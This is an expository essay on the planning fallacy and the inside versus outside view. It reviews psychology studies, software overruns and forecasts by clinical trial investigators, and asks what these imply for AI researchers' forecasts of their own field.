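# The planning fallacy and inside-view optimism in AI researchers' forecasts of their own field

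## The planning fallacy, the inside view and forecasts of AI

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, or what it will cost, despite knowing that similar projects overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s, with people who plan their own work in mind, such as scientists and writers. AI researchers plan their own work too, but other people mostly want them to forecast the year by which machines will be able to do some task, whoever builds the machines. Researchers make that forecast from very close to the work, and it is an open question whether this closeness helps or misleads them, and whether the planning fallacy has much to do with it.

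### The curriculum committee

The best-known example of the fallacy is Kahneman's own. He recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that in the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. He put together a team to design it and write the textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development and then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday afternoon meetings, they had written a detailed syllabus outline and a couple of chapters and run a few sample lessons, and everyone thought the project was going well.

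One Friday Kahneman asked each member to write down, before any discussion, how long the team would need to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates, including Fox's, ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

Kahneman then asked Fox whether he knew of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. Fox knew of quite a few, several of them in detail. Kahneman asked him to picture those teams at the stage this one had reached and to say how much longer they had needed. After a silence, Fox estimated that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Among the teams that did finish, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman then asked how the present team compared with the others in skills and resources, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

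The team discussed this for a few minutes and went back to work. The book took another eight years. By then Kahneman had left Israel, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

This is thin evidence, as Kahneman acknowledges. He calls the close match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight a fluke. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) told a group of business leaders that he had repeated the story so often that he could not say whether he remembered the event or the story. He found it interesting that Fox already had everything he needed to see that two years was a ridiculous answer, but wrote it down anyway. "There was no contact between something he knew and something he said," Kahneman said. Someone in the audience suggested that Fox was just being tactful. Kahneman rejected this, and the fact that he had collected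 the estimates privately somewhat supports him. Making honesty easier would help if Fox had a good forecast and was tactfully keeping it to himself, but on Kahneman's account he had no such forecast until somebody asked him a different question.

### Inside view and outside view

Fox's first answer came from the inside view, in which a forecaster works from the details of the case, such as its steps, plans and foreseeable obstacles. The team knew how many chapters the book would have and how long the first two had taken, so they extrapolated, and the more cautious members probably added a few months for safety. Kahneman could later explain why the extrapolation was bad. The first chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team was probably at its most committed when it wrote them. The work was then interrupted by divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which no one could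 have put in a schedule.

The second answer came from the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Here the reference class was other teams that had written a curriculum where none existed. Fox did not have to foresee particular setbacks, such as a divorce, to get a better estimate, because the seven to ten years those teams took already included their delays.

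Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the reasoning behind the distinction before the labels existed. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US military that they published under the same title in 1979, they introduced the term "planning fallacy" and wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach to prediction. Singular information, in their terms, concerns the particular case, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that the planning fallacy results when people do this with a plan.

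Kahneman and Tversky argue that neglecting past cases makes estimates too low, and not just wrong, because small risks add up. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one goes on strike, the weather holds, and so on. Each of these disturbances is unlikely on its own, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A planner who considers them one by one will correctly dismiss each as unlikely and end up with a schedule that will probably fail. Adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes this, because people start from the original estimate and do not adjust it enough.

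*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, applied the idea to business decisions and is the usual reference for the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Kahneman and Lovallo traced overoptimistic forecasts to a habit of treating each problem as unique, which leads forecasters to anchor on their plan or scenario and neglect the statistics of past cases. People have since stretched both terms. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists several related senses and notes a 2021 proposal to drop the terms as too ambiguous. In Kahneman's narrower and more useful sense, a forecast counts as an outside view only if someone can say which past cases it rests on.

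The difficulty with the outside view is choosing which cases to compare. Kahneman thought the choice was straightforward for the committee, but it is much less so for a machine that nobody has built before. Most of the argument over correcting forecasts with a reference class is about which cases to use.

In the 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people neglect past cases more when something makes a problem seem unique, such as knowing the case in detail or being intensely involved in it. This is the theoretical reason to distrust forecasts by researchers who are close to the work. Kahneman and Tversky offered no experiment to support the claim, and said that nobody had yet systematically tested the procedures they recommended.

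### Optimism bias and overconfidence

Writers on forecasting often confuse the planning fallacy with two other errors. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts because the errors can bias a predicted date in different directions.

Optimism bias is a general tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. A football supporter who expects the team to finish higher every season than it ever does has an optimism bias, even though the supporter has no part in the team's performance. The planning fallacy concerns the forecaster's own project, and it requires that the forecaster know how similar projects went. Kahneman and Tversky's example is the scientist or writer who has missed one schedule after another and still underestimates the next project. A first-time author who guesses too low because they have no idea how long books take is not committing the planning fallacy. Kahneman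 and Tversky granted that wishful thinking is sometimes a cause of the fallacy, but they doubted that it was the whole explanation, since people underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

Optimism bias can make forecasts of AI too early or too late, so knowing that AI researchers are optimistic is not enough to predict the direction of their errors. An optimistic researcher who looks forward to powerful AI will expect it soon, while one who dreads it will expect it late.

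Overconfidence in forecasts means giving ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a publisher is 98 percent sure that a new textbook will sell between 3,000 and 25,000 copies. If she gives many such ranges and knows as much as she thinks she does, about 2 percent of the outcomes should fall outside them. In the research that Kahneman and Tversky summarized, typically more than 25 percent did. The error can go in either direction. Someone who is nearly certain that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2035 is just as overconfident if such milestones often arrive in 2027 as if they often arrive in 2045.

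Closeness to a subject may even reduce overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to give ranges for two distances that are about equal. The true figure fell outside the range in 28 percent of answers for New Delhi to Peking, but in only 15 percent for London to Tel Aviv, which the respondents knew more about. Weather forecasters, who predict temperatures every day and see the results the next morning, gave ranges that were about as wide as they should have been. If this carries over, closeness leads people to overlook the record of past cases and also makes them more realistic about how much they know. However, guessing distances is very different from forecasting a technology, and nobody who forecasts AI decades ahead can check the result the next day.

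### Which way a forecast can miss, and whose work it is about

A forecast is early if the predicted date falls before the actual one, which means the forecaster expected faster progress than occurred. It is late if the predicted date falls after the actual one, which means the forecaster expected slower progress. If a machine first manages some task in 2025, a forecast of 2020 was early and a forecast of 2040 was late, regardless of when either was made.

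Careful forecasters give probabilities, so their forecasts are often scored by comparing the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of an event with the year it happens. A single miss is then almost no evidence of bias, because a good forecaster's dates should be too early about half the time and too late the other half. Bias would appear as a tendency to miss in one direction across many different events. Many people's forecasts of one event are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since a single surprise can throw them all off. The planning fallacy predicts that forecasts will tend to be too early, so if people close to AI tend to give dates that are too late, something else must explain it.

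The other distinction is between project forecasts, which concern work the forecaster's own team will do, and field forecasts, which concern what anyone in the field will achieve. The committee's estimate of two years was a project forecast. Kahneman and Tversky also mention a field forecast, the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, and class it among essentially unique problems, for which little or no distributional information exists. This makes it hard to explain AI forecasts by the planning fallacy, because the fallacy consists in ignoring a record that the forecaster knows, and some field forecasts may have no agreed record.

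Some forecasts are hard to classify as being about one project or the whole field. When the head of an AI company predicts the year the company will build a system that matches human experts, that is a project forecast. But if the company is in the lead, listeners will take it as a forecast for the whole field, and the speaker may intend both.

### Forecasts of AI

The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. An HLMI forecast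 is about as pure a forecast about the field as one could write, because it does not depend on who builds the machines or whether any employer buys them.

Because HLMI has not arrived, the only forecasts of it that can be shown wrong so far are those that predicted it too early, for dates that have already passed. Anyone who judged researchers on HLMI alone would therefore find only early errors, even if most researchers expected it much too late. Late errors can be found only in forecasts of narrower milestones that machines have already reached, which is why forecasts of particular tasks matter as much as forecasts of HLMI.

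Most of the evidence about researchers' expectations comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents, who have all published at leading AI venues, give dates or probabilities for HLMI and for many narrower tasks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers wrote to around 20,000 authors from six venues for the 2023 round, and 2,778 took part.

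Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, argue that researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and its history, but that they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. They may lack general forecasting skill, or know little about the non-technical factors that speed up or slow down a technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that expert surveys draw on direct knowledge of technical progress, but warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

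Working closely on AI may bias forecasts of it in either direction, and the possible explanations would produce different patterns of error. If researchers err because they are absorbed in the details of a plan, their errors should be larger for their own projects than for other people's. If the field attracts people who already expected fast progress, closeness did not cause the error, and they would have made it before they entered. If the cause is money or reputation, the dates people announce should be earlier than the dates they give in private. Closeness could also lead researchers to predict progress too late, because someone who spends every day on what a system cannot yet do could easily come to expect too little of it.

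## Why people underestimate how long their own tasks will take

Kahneman and Tversky left open whether experiments would support their account of the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found very little research on the question. They ran five studies in which students predicted when they or other students would finish theses, essays and household chores.

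### From a plan to a date

Their explanation is that people asked for a finishing date imagine how the work will go and forecast the day on which they imagine finishing. A student with an essay to write might picture a trip to the library on Monday, reading on Tuesday and a draft over the weekend. Because the student is imagining how the essay will get done, the plan seldom includes a bout of flu or a lost file.

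People remember their past delays, which should make them less optimistic about their next task. In a classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about 68 percent of their earlier projects later than they expected. But people tend to explain each delay by something that seems unlikely to happen again. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who takes work home every weekend and never finishes it. If he blames his in-laws' visit for last weekend, and they are away this weekend, he sees no reason to expect the same result, even though something else, such as a broken boiler, could interrupt him.

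Finally, people believe the date they predict is realistic. This is the easiest part of the account to doubt, because a student might give a researcher the date he hopes for, or the one that makes him look diligent.

### The thesis students

For their first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honors thesis. Each student gave a best guess of when they would submit, then predicted the date if everything went as well as possible and the date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis was submitted. The students took 55.5 days on average.

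| What the student predicted | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they probably understate the delay. The best guess was only about a week later than the best case, but more than two weeks earlier than the worst case. The worst-case dates are the most surprising. Nearly everyone should beat a true worst case, and fewer than half the students did. (The average worst-case date was about a week too early, but with so few students that gap could be due to chance.)

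"As poorly as it possibly could" is vague, and students may have read it as "fairly badly". The same three psychologists avoided this problem in a later study, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in his post *Planning fallacy*. They asked students for the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project. The students were overconfident. Only 13 percent finished by the first date, 19 percent by the second and 45 percent by the third.

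Buehler and colleagues also checked whether students were just trying to make a good impression. They asked 104 students about one piece of schoolwork and one other job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Some students knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results, but this made no difference. On average, the students expected to finish the schoolwork in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish the other jobs in 5.0 days but took 9.2. They were on average 74 percent sure of their dates for the schoolwork, and met 37 percent of them. Most of them seem to have believed their predictions, although they faced no penalty for being wrong.

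### What people think about while they predict

In the third study, 78 students sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project and how it would probably go. Only 3 percent were about possible obstacles, and 7 percent were about past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. The students expected to finish in 6.0 days, and those who had finished when the researchers called took 7.1 days.

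The students then recalled a time when they had finished something later than expected, and a time when a friend had. Judges rated the explanations on seven-point scales. Students attributed their own lateness to more temporary causes than a friend's (4.7 against 3.8), and to causes more specific to that project (4.2 against 3.6). This fits the story about the in-laws. But the students chose which occasions to describe, and Buehler and colleagues point out that the students may have picked delays of their own that really were exceptional.

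The recordings also cannot show that neglecting the past causes the error. Students who met their predictions were not reliably more likely to have mentioned past projects than students who missed them. People may not report everything that influences them. The students hardly talked about deadlines, even though their predictions followed their deadlines closely.

A better test is to make people think about the past and see whether their predictions change. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer secretly logged when they finished it. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out what date it implied for this assignment, and described how they could plausibly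 finish then.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Average size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days |

Remembering past tasks did almost nothing by itself to reduce the bias. The second group had just written down that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they still underestimated how long the new task would take. Only the students who had to apply their record to the current task lost the bias. Something similar happened to Fox on the curriculum committee.

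Even so, the third group's predictions missed by as much on average as everyone else's. Some students now predicted dates that were too late, which offset the predictions that were still too early. The exercise made students more cautious whether or not they needed to be. The third group also had to imagine the assignment going more slowly than planned, and that alone, rather than thinking about the past, might have made them more cautious.

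### "Realistic" plans and best cases

A later series of experiments makes this last possibility less likely. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, had students describe how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some just described how the work would get done. Outside raters scored the descriptions for optimism on a ten-point scale. The best cases averaged 8.5, the worst cases 2.7 and the descriptions meant to be realistic 7.4. The realistic descriptions mentioned an average of about half a problem each, compared with nearly six in the worst cases.

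Afterwards, all the students predicted when they would actually finish. Those who had just written about everything going wrong did not predict later dates than the others. On average, students predicted they would finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished on it. None expected to miss the deadline, but 20 percent did. In two further experiments, students wrote more than one scenario. The pessimistic scenarios again had no detectable effect on their predictions, even when students wrote the worst case first.

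Students seem to ignore pessimistic scenarios even when they are likely. The students and the outside raters both found the worst cases less plausible, which might have explained why the students ignored them. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked another 98 students for scenarios about filing their tax returns, and told some to make the scenario likely and others to make it unlikely. Students who wrote a likely optimistic scenario expected to file 19 days before the deadline, compared with 12 days for those who wrote an unlikely one. For students who wrote pessimistic scenarios, likelihood made no reliable difference to when they expected to file.

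Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people do not want to believe a task will go badly. If so, the planning fallacy would come partly from wishful thinking, as Kahneman and Tversky had allowed, and not only from looking at the wrong information. This would also explain why telling planners to "consider what could go wrong" does so little. They can list the problems but will assume they can get around them.

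### Predicting for someone else

If people err because they are absorbed in their own plans, their predictions about other people's tasks should be better, or at least different. Buehler and colleagues tested this with the computer tutorial. They matched each of the 41 students who had simply made a prediction with three new students, called observers. The observers read the original student's instructions, deadline and predicted date. Some also read the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, some read the student's account of how past assignments had gone, and some read both. The observers then predicted when that student would finish.

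The students had predicted 5.5 days for themselves, and the observers had predicted 8.5. The actual average was 6.8 days, so the students underestimated by 1.3 days and the observers overestimated by 1.7. The observers were no more accurate than the students.

Part of the reason is that observers used the student's record. In their written reasoning, 48 percent of observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2.4 percent of the students themselves. But observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans, without any information about past assignments, still predicted 8.0 days. They were also about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. An observer reading a plan is judging whether to believe it rather than working out how to do the task, and that alone would make the observer look for problems.

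Newby-Clark and colleagues found that observers, unlike the writers, also took pessimistic scenarios into account. They gave the tax scenarios to 98 new students, who knew that the experimenters had told the writers whether to be optimistic or pessimistic. Observers who read an optimistic scenario expected the writer to file about 22 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one expected about 6. They gave the scenarios far too much weight, since the assigned tone had no effect on when the writers filed. The comparison is imperfect because the writers knew more about their own affairs than an observer could learn from a page, and may have had good reasons to discount the pessimistic version.

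People may be able to adopt some of the observer's attitude themselves. A Colby College guide to the research describes a 2012 study by Buehler and others in which people pictured themselves doing a task as if watching someone else. They thought of more possible setbacks and focused less on wanting to finish.

Colleagues on the same project are poor substitutes for outside observers. In a 2005 experiment summarized by the British Psychological Society, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin found that people gave more optimistic time estimates after discussing a task as a group. In their notes, participants focused on factors such as their own and their teammates' skill. The researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them. But the curriculum committee's separate estimates were still years too early, so combining individual forecasts may only keep a group from making the error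 worse.

An AI researcher who forecasts the whole field is partly an observer, because other people will do most of the work. If the results with students carried over, such a researcher might be too cautious about other laboratories and too hopeful about their own. But students and tax returns are very different from AI research, and Buehler and colleagues expected observers to rely on the past record, so observers would also predict too early a finish whenever a task takes longer than that record suggests.

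### Do people misremember how long things took?

These explanations assume that people remember roughly how long past tasks took but fail to use that knowledge. In *Underestimating the duration of future events* (2005), Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories when they predict, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. People rarely time what they do, so these memories are guesses. Someone who spent five hours on a report but remembers spending three will predict three for the next one, even if they take the outside view.

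The two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If people underestimate because they ignore their memories, they should underestimate at least as much when they have no memories to consult. If the memories themselves are the problem, the underestimation should disappear. Psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, tested this by having students fold three origami rabbits. Students who had never made one expected to need a median of 20 minutes and took a median of 11. Others, who estimated their time only after finishing, thought they had taken 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment, students who had already folded some rabbits underestimated how long the next three would take, by about as much as others underestimated the time they had just spent. A little experience had turned an overestimate into an underestimate, which fits the memory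 explanation but is hard to explain if people simply ignore the past.

The memory account also suggests that telling people the true times would improve their predictions. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In two experiments, one on counting paper and one on writing essays, they told students how long an earlier task had really taken them before the students predicted a similar one. In a third, they approached people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long a task took other people on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three. When Buehler and colleagues instead had students recall their own past, the bias disappeared but the errors were as large as before.

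Griffin and Buehler replied to the memory account in 2005. The best evidence for their side comes from the computer tutorial study, in which students remembered typically finishing assignments about a day before the deadline. They predicted that they would finish this one several days before it, and they did, though by fewer days than predicted. Forecasts based on their memories would have been too late, so a rosy memory cannot explain why their actual forecasts were too early. In their answer, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie described memory bias as coexisting with the planning fallacy, which is a much weaker claim than saying it replaces the fallacy.

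The two sides also mostly measured different things, one the working time a task takes, such as the minutes needed to fold a rabbit, and the other the date it is finished, such as the day a thesis is done. *Backward planning*, an article on whether planning backwards from the deadline makes predictions more realistic, warns that a bias in predicted completion dates does not imply a bias in predicted working time. A student may correctly predict that a tutorial will take an hour and still finish it two days late because she did something else first. Bad memory for durations is a good explanation of errors in predicted working time, but Buehler and colleagues' account, in which people neglect interruptions, seems to explain errors in predicted dates better. A large research project can suffer from both kinds of error.

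### Short tasks, rewards and lists

People often overestimate how long short tasks will take and underestimate long ones. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks that took less than about two minutes and underestimate longer ones, whether they were remembering the duration or predicting it. *From Origami to Software Development*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review of research on time prediction, found a similar pattern.

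Some underestimation doesn't require optimism. Suppose someone's tasks take 10 minutes on average, and he has only a vague idea how long each one will take. A sensible guess will lie between the average and the truth. If it lies halfway, he will guess 6 minutes for a 2-minute task and 14 minutes for an 18-minute one. He overestimates the short task and underestimates the long one, but is right on average. Most projects that people worry about, including the software and research projects known for running over, are long, so this pull towards the average could explain part of their underestimation. It can't explain all of it, because the students and observers in the tutorial experiment predicted the same assignment and erred in opposite directions.

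Rewards also affect predictions, and the effect depends on what is rewarded. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The theory fits earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Taxpayers expecting a refund, for example, are more optimistic about how soon they will file. A planner under pressure to finish quickly therefore gives less reliable completion dates than one who would lose something by being wrong.

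Another common suggestion is to divide a task into parts before estimating it. The Colby College guide recommends replacing "homework" with items such as chemistry notes and a history article. This should help a planner who would otherwise have forgotten the chemistry notes. But in studies, having people break tasks into components has mostly failed to make their predictions more accurate, perhaps because a list only adds time for the parts they think of.

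### Biased dates in the right order

The thesis students' predictions were off by three weeks on average, but they were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose four projects have the predicted and actual times below. The last two columns show what happens if someone multiplies every prediction by 1.64, the ratio of total actual to total predicted time, or ignores the predictions and guesses the average of 41 days for every project.

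| Project | Predicted | Actual | Predicted × 1.64 | Same guess for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days | 18 days | 16.4 days | 41 days |
| B | 20 days | 31 days | 32.8 days | 41 days |
| C | 30 days | 52 days | 49.2 days | 41 days |
| D | 40 days | 63 days | 65.6 days | 41 days |
| Average size of miss | 16 days | | 2.2 days | 16.5 days |

Every prediction in the second column is too early, but together they rank the four projects correctly. Using the same guess for all four projects has no bias, yet it misses by slightly more than the biased predictions do. That guess also cannot be improved, because it contains no information about which project will take longest. A single correction would make the biased predictions very accurate.

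That correction is easy here because all four projects ran over by a similar proportion and their outcomes were already known. The errors in real predictions are less consistent. For the schoolwork in Buehler and colleagues' second study, the correlation was only 0.36, so multiplying those predictions by a constant would have left large errors. The distinction still matters for judging AI forecasts, because a researcher may know which milestones will come first even if all their dates are several years too early.

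## How researchers and engineers have forecast their own projects

The students who misjudged their theses and tutorials had little experience of such work and lost nothing by being wrong. Engineers and scientists have usually finished similar projects before, and someone is paying for the one they are forecasting. If the bias came mostly from inexperience or from having nothing at stake, engineers and scientists should show little of it.

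A project forecast can be wrong about how long the work will take or about whether it will succeed. A drug trial, for example, can finish on schedule and show that the drug does nothing. A scientist who expects too many successes has an optimism bias but may still estimate schedules accurately.

### Software overruns

Before starting a project, software companies usually estimate how many working hours it will need. If a project estimated at 1,000 hours takes 1,300, its effort overrun is 30 percent. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun at about 30 percent and finds little change since the 1980s.

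Much of the evidence comes from asking managers. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) compared ten surveys from six Western countries. The earliest used interviews with managers about 72 projects at 23 large American organizations, and the others used questionnaires. Between 60 and 80 percent of projects went over budget or finished late, and the average overrun was between 30 and 40 percent in most of the surveys that measured it. None of the surveys used a random sample, response rates were often below 50 percent, and managers may have played down their overruns. *A Survey on Software Estimation in the Norwegian Industry* (Molokken-Ostvold, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2004) found an average effort overrun of 41 percent, based on interviews with managers about 52 projects at 18 companies.

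People often quote a much higher figure from the 1994 *Chaos Report* by the consultancy Standish Group. Some give its average cost overrun as 89 percent and others as 189 percent. Jørgensen and Moløkken give reasons to doubt the number in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*. Standish refused to tell them how it had chosen its respondents, and its questionnaire apparently had no way to record a project that came in under its estimate.

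An average overrun of 30 percent doesn't prove that estimators are biased. Suppose five projects are each estimated at 100 hours and take 80, 90, 100, 120 and 260 hours. Two come in under the estimate and two go over, so the estimates look unbiased, but the average is 130 hours because one project ran far over. Projects can overrun by any amount but can't come in under by more than 100 percent, so some average overrun is likely even when planners are honest and sensible. But this can't be the whole explanation, because well over half of real projects go over. In the American interviews, 61 percent of projects exceeded their budgets and only 10 percent came in below them.

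Jørgensen thinks that much of the remaining overrun comes from how clients choose suppliers. Suppose five companies estimate a 1,000-hour job at 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300 hours. Their average is exactly right, but if the client picks the lowest estimate, the project will overrun by 43 percent and the client will conclude that software companies are too optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse. It fits Jørgensen's finding that underestimation is strongest where suppliers compete on price. He finds no general tendency to underestimate software that companies develop for themselves, and sometimes finds that they overestimate it.

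This does not fit well with the view that anyone absorbed in a plan will underestimate the work, because in-house developers are at least as absorbed as contractors. Perhaps in-house estimates are generous and the work expands to match, which Jørgensen says can happen when estimates are too high. Most AI research is also done in-house, but teams inside a laboratory compete for staff and computing power. Managers who approve the proposals with the most attractive schedules will get overruns for the same reason as a client who takes the lowest bid.

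Estimators are also easy to mislead. Jørgensen reports that people who know the client's budget or preferred date give estimates too close to it, usually without noticing, and that calling a project "small and simple" can lower the estimate. No one has found a reliable way to undo these effects. The ranges professionals give for a project's effort are also consistently too narrow, which is the overconfidence that Kahneman and Tversky described.

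### Experience and measured optimism

Relevant experience helps software estimators somewhat, but years in the job don't predict well who will estimate accurately. Skill seems to matter more. The least skilled developers tend to give the lowest estimates for larger programming tasks and the highest for small ones. This looks like the pull towards the average again, which should be strongest in people who understand a task poorly.

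An optimistic personality is an even worse guide. In *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen and Faugli asked 14 senior project managers at one Norwegian company to estimate the effort for the same real project from its written specification. The managers then filled in a standard questionnaire on how far they expect good things to happen to them. The more optimistic managers gave slightly lower estimates (a correlation of −0.17), but the difference could easily be chance. With only 14 people, a correlation must reach about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link. It does make a strong link unlikely, and a company would need a strong link to choose its estimators by questionnaire.

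Jørgensen and Faugli also gave a different optimism test to 25 software engineering students who were predicting an exam grade, a forecast of success rather than time. Early in the semester, 16 students expected an A or a B. Just after the exam, only five still did, but nine got one. The test had classed 15 of the 25 as very pessimistic, and the most pessimistic student predicted an A and got a D. Excluding optimistic people from scheduling would probably not improve schedules much.

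### Investigators and their own clinical trials

Clinical trials are a good test of scientists' forecasts because a public registry records how many patients each trial plans to recruit and when it should finish. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probability that their own trial would find a statistically significant benefit, recruit all its planned patients, and finish collecting its main data by the registered date. Of these investigators, 740 replied.

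| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The first row concerns scientific success and the last concerns time. Recruitment falls between the two, since a trial that stays open longer can usually find more patients. The investigators were too optimistic about all of them, but their forecasts of time were by far the worst. A third of the investigators gave themselves at least a 90 percent chance of finishing on time.

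The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives 90 percent to an event that never happens scores 0.9², or 0.81. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The investigators would have scored better on their finishing dates by answering 50 percent every time.

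They would have done better still by using the record of other trials. Among similar registered trials that had been completed, 27.3 percent finished on time, and forecasting that chance for every trial would have scored 0.14. The figure was about twice the rate at which the investigators' own trials finished on time, perhaps because it left out trials that were still running late, but this outside view still easily beat the forecasts of the investigators, who knew each trial best.

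The investigators had some ability to predict which treatments would work. When one trial found a benefit and another didn't, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76 percent of the time. When one trial finished on time and another didn't, the one that finished on time had the higher forecast 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lowering all the forecasts of finishing on time would correct their average but leave them almost useless for predicting which trials would be late, so a single correction would help much less here than with the thesis students' dates.

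These results probably exaggerate the size of the problem. A trial that closed a week late counts the same as one that closed three years late. Five out of six investigators did not reply. Those who did spent a few minutes on an unpaid email survey, and some may have wanted to sound confident about their own trial. But none of this easily explains a gap between 72 and 13 percent.

Ignorance of past shortfalls doesn't explain these overestimates well either, because people who run trials joke about them. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, under which planners should divide the number of patients anyone promises by at least ten. People in the profession know about the error and still make it, which fits the definition of the planning fallacy very well.

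Personal involvement may matter less for forecasts of success. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurologists in which researchers did not find a trial's own investigators any more hopeful about the treatment than independent experts.

### Two summer plans in early AI

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in one summer.

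The workshop took place in 1956 and is now famous mainly for giving the field its name. People came and went, and the group as a whole produced no such advance. The most impressive program presented there, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, could prove theorems in logic, but they had done most of the work on it before they arrived. Machines could not hold an ordinary conversation until more than half a century later.

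Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate. They also argue that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, since its writers knew more about the subject than almost anyone. They judge the early work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider, very prescient, even though they say that by any reasonable standard people should have trusted the Dartmouth group over him.

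"Wildly inaccurate" may be a little harsh. The proposal's promise of a significant advance on at least one problem was vague and fairly modest, and a generous judge might say that the Logic Theorist fulfilled it. But the proposal clearly underestimated the size of the problems, assuming that a good team could make real headway on them between June and August.

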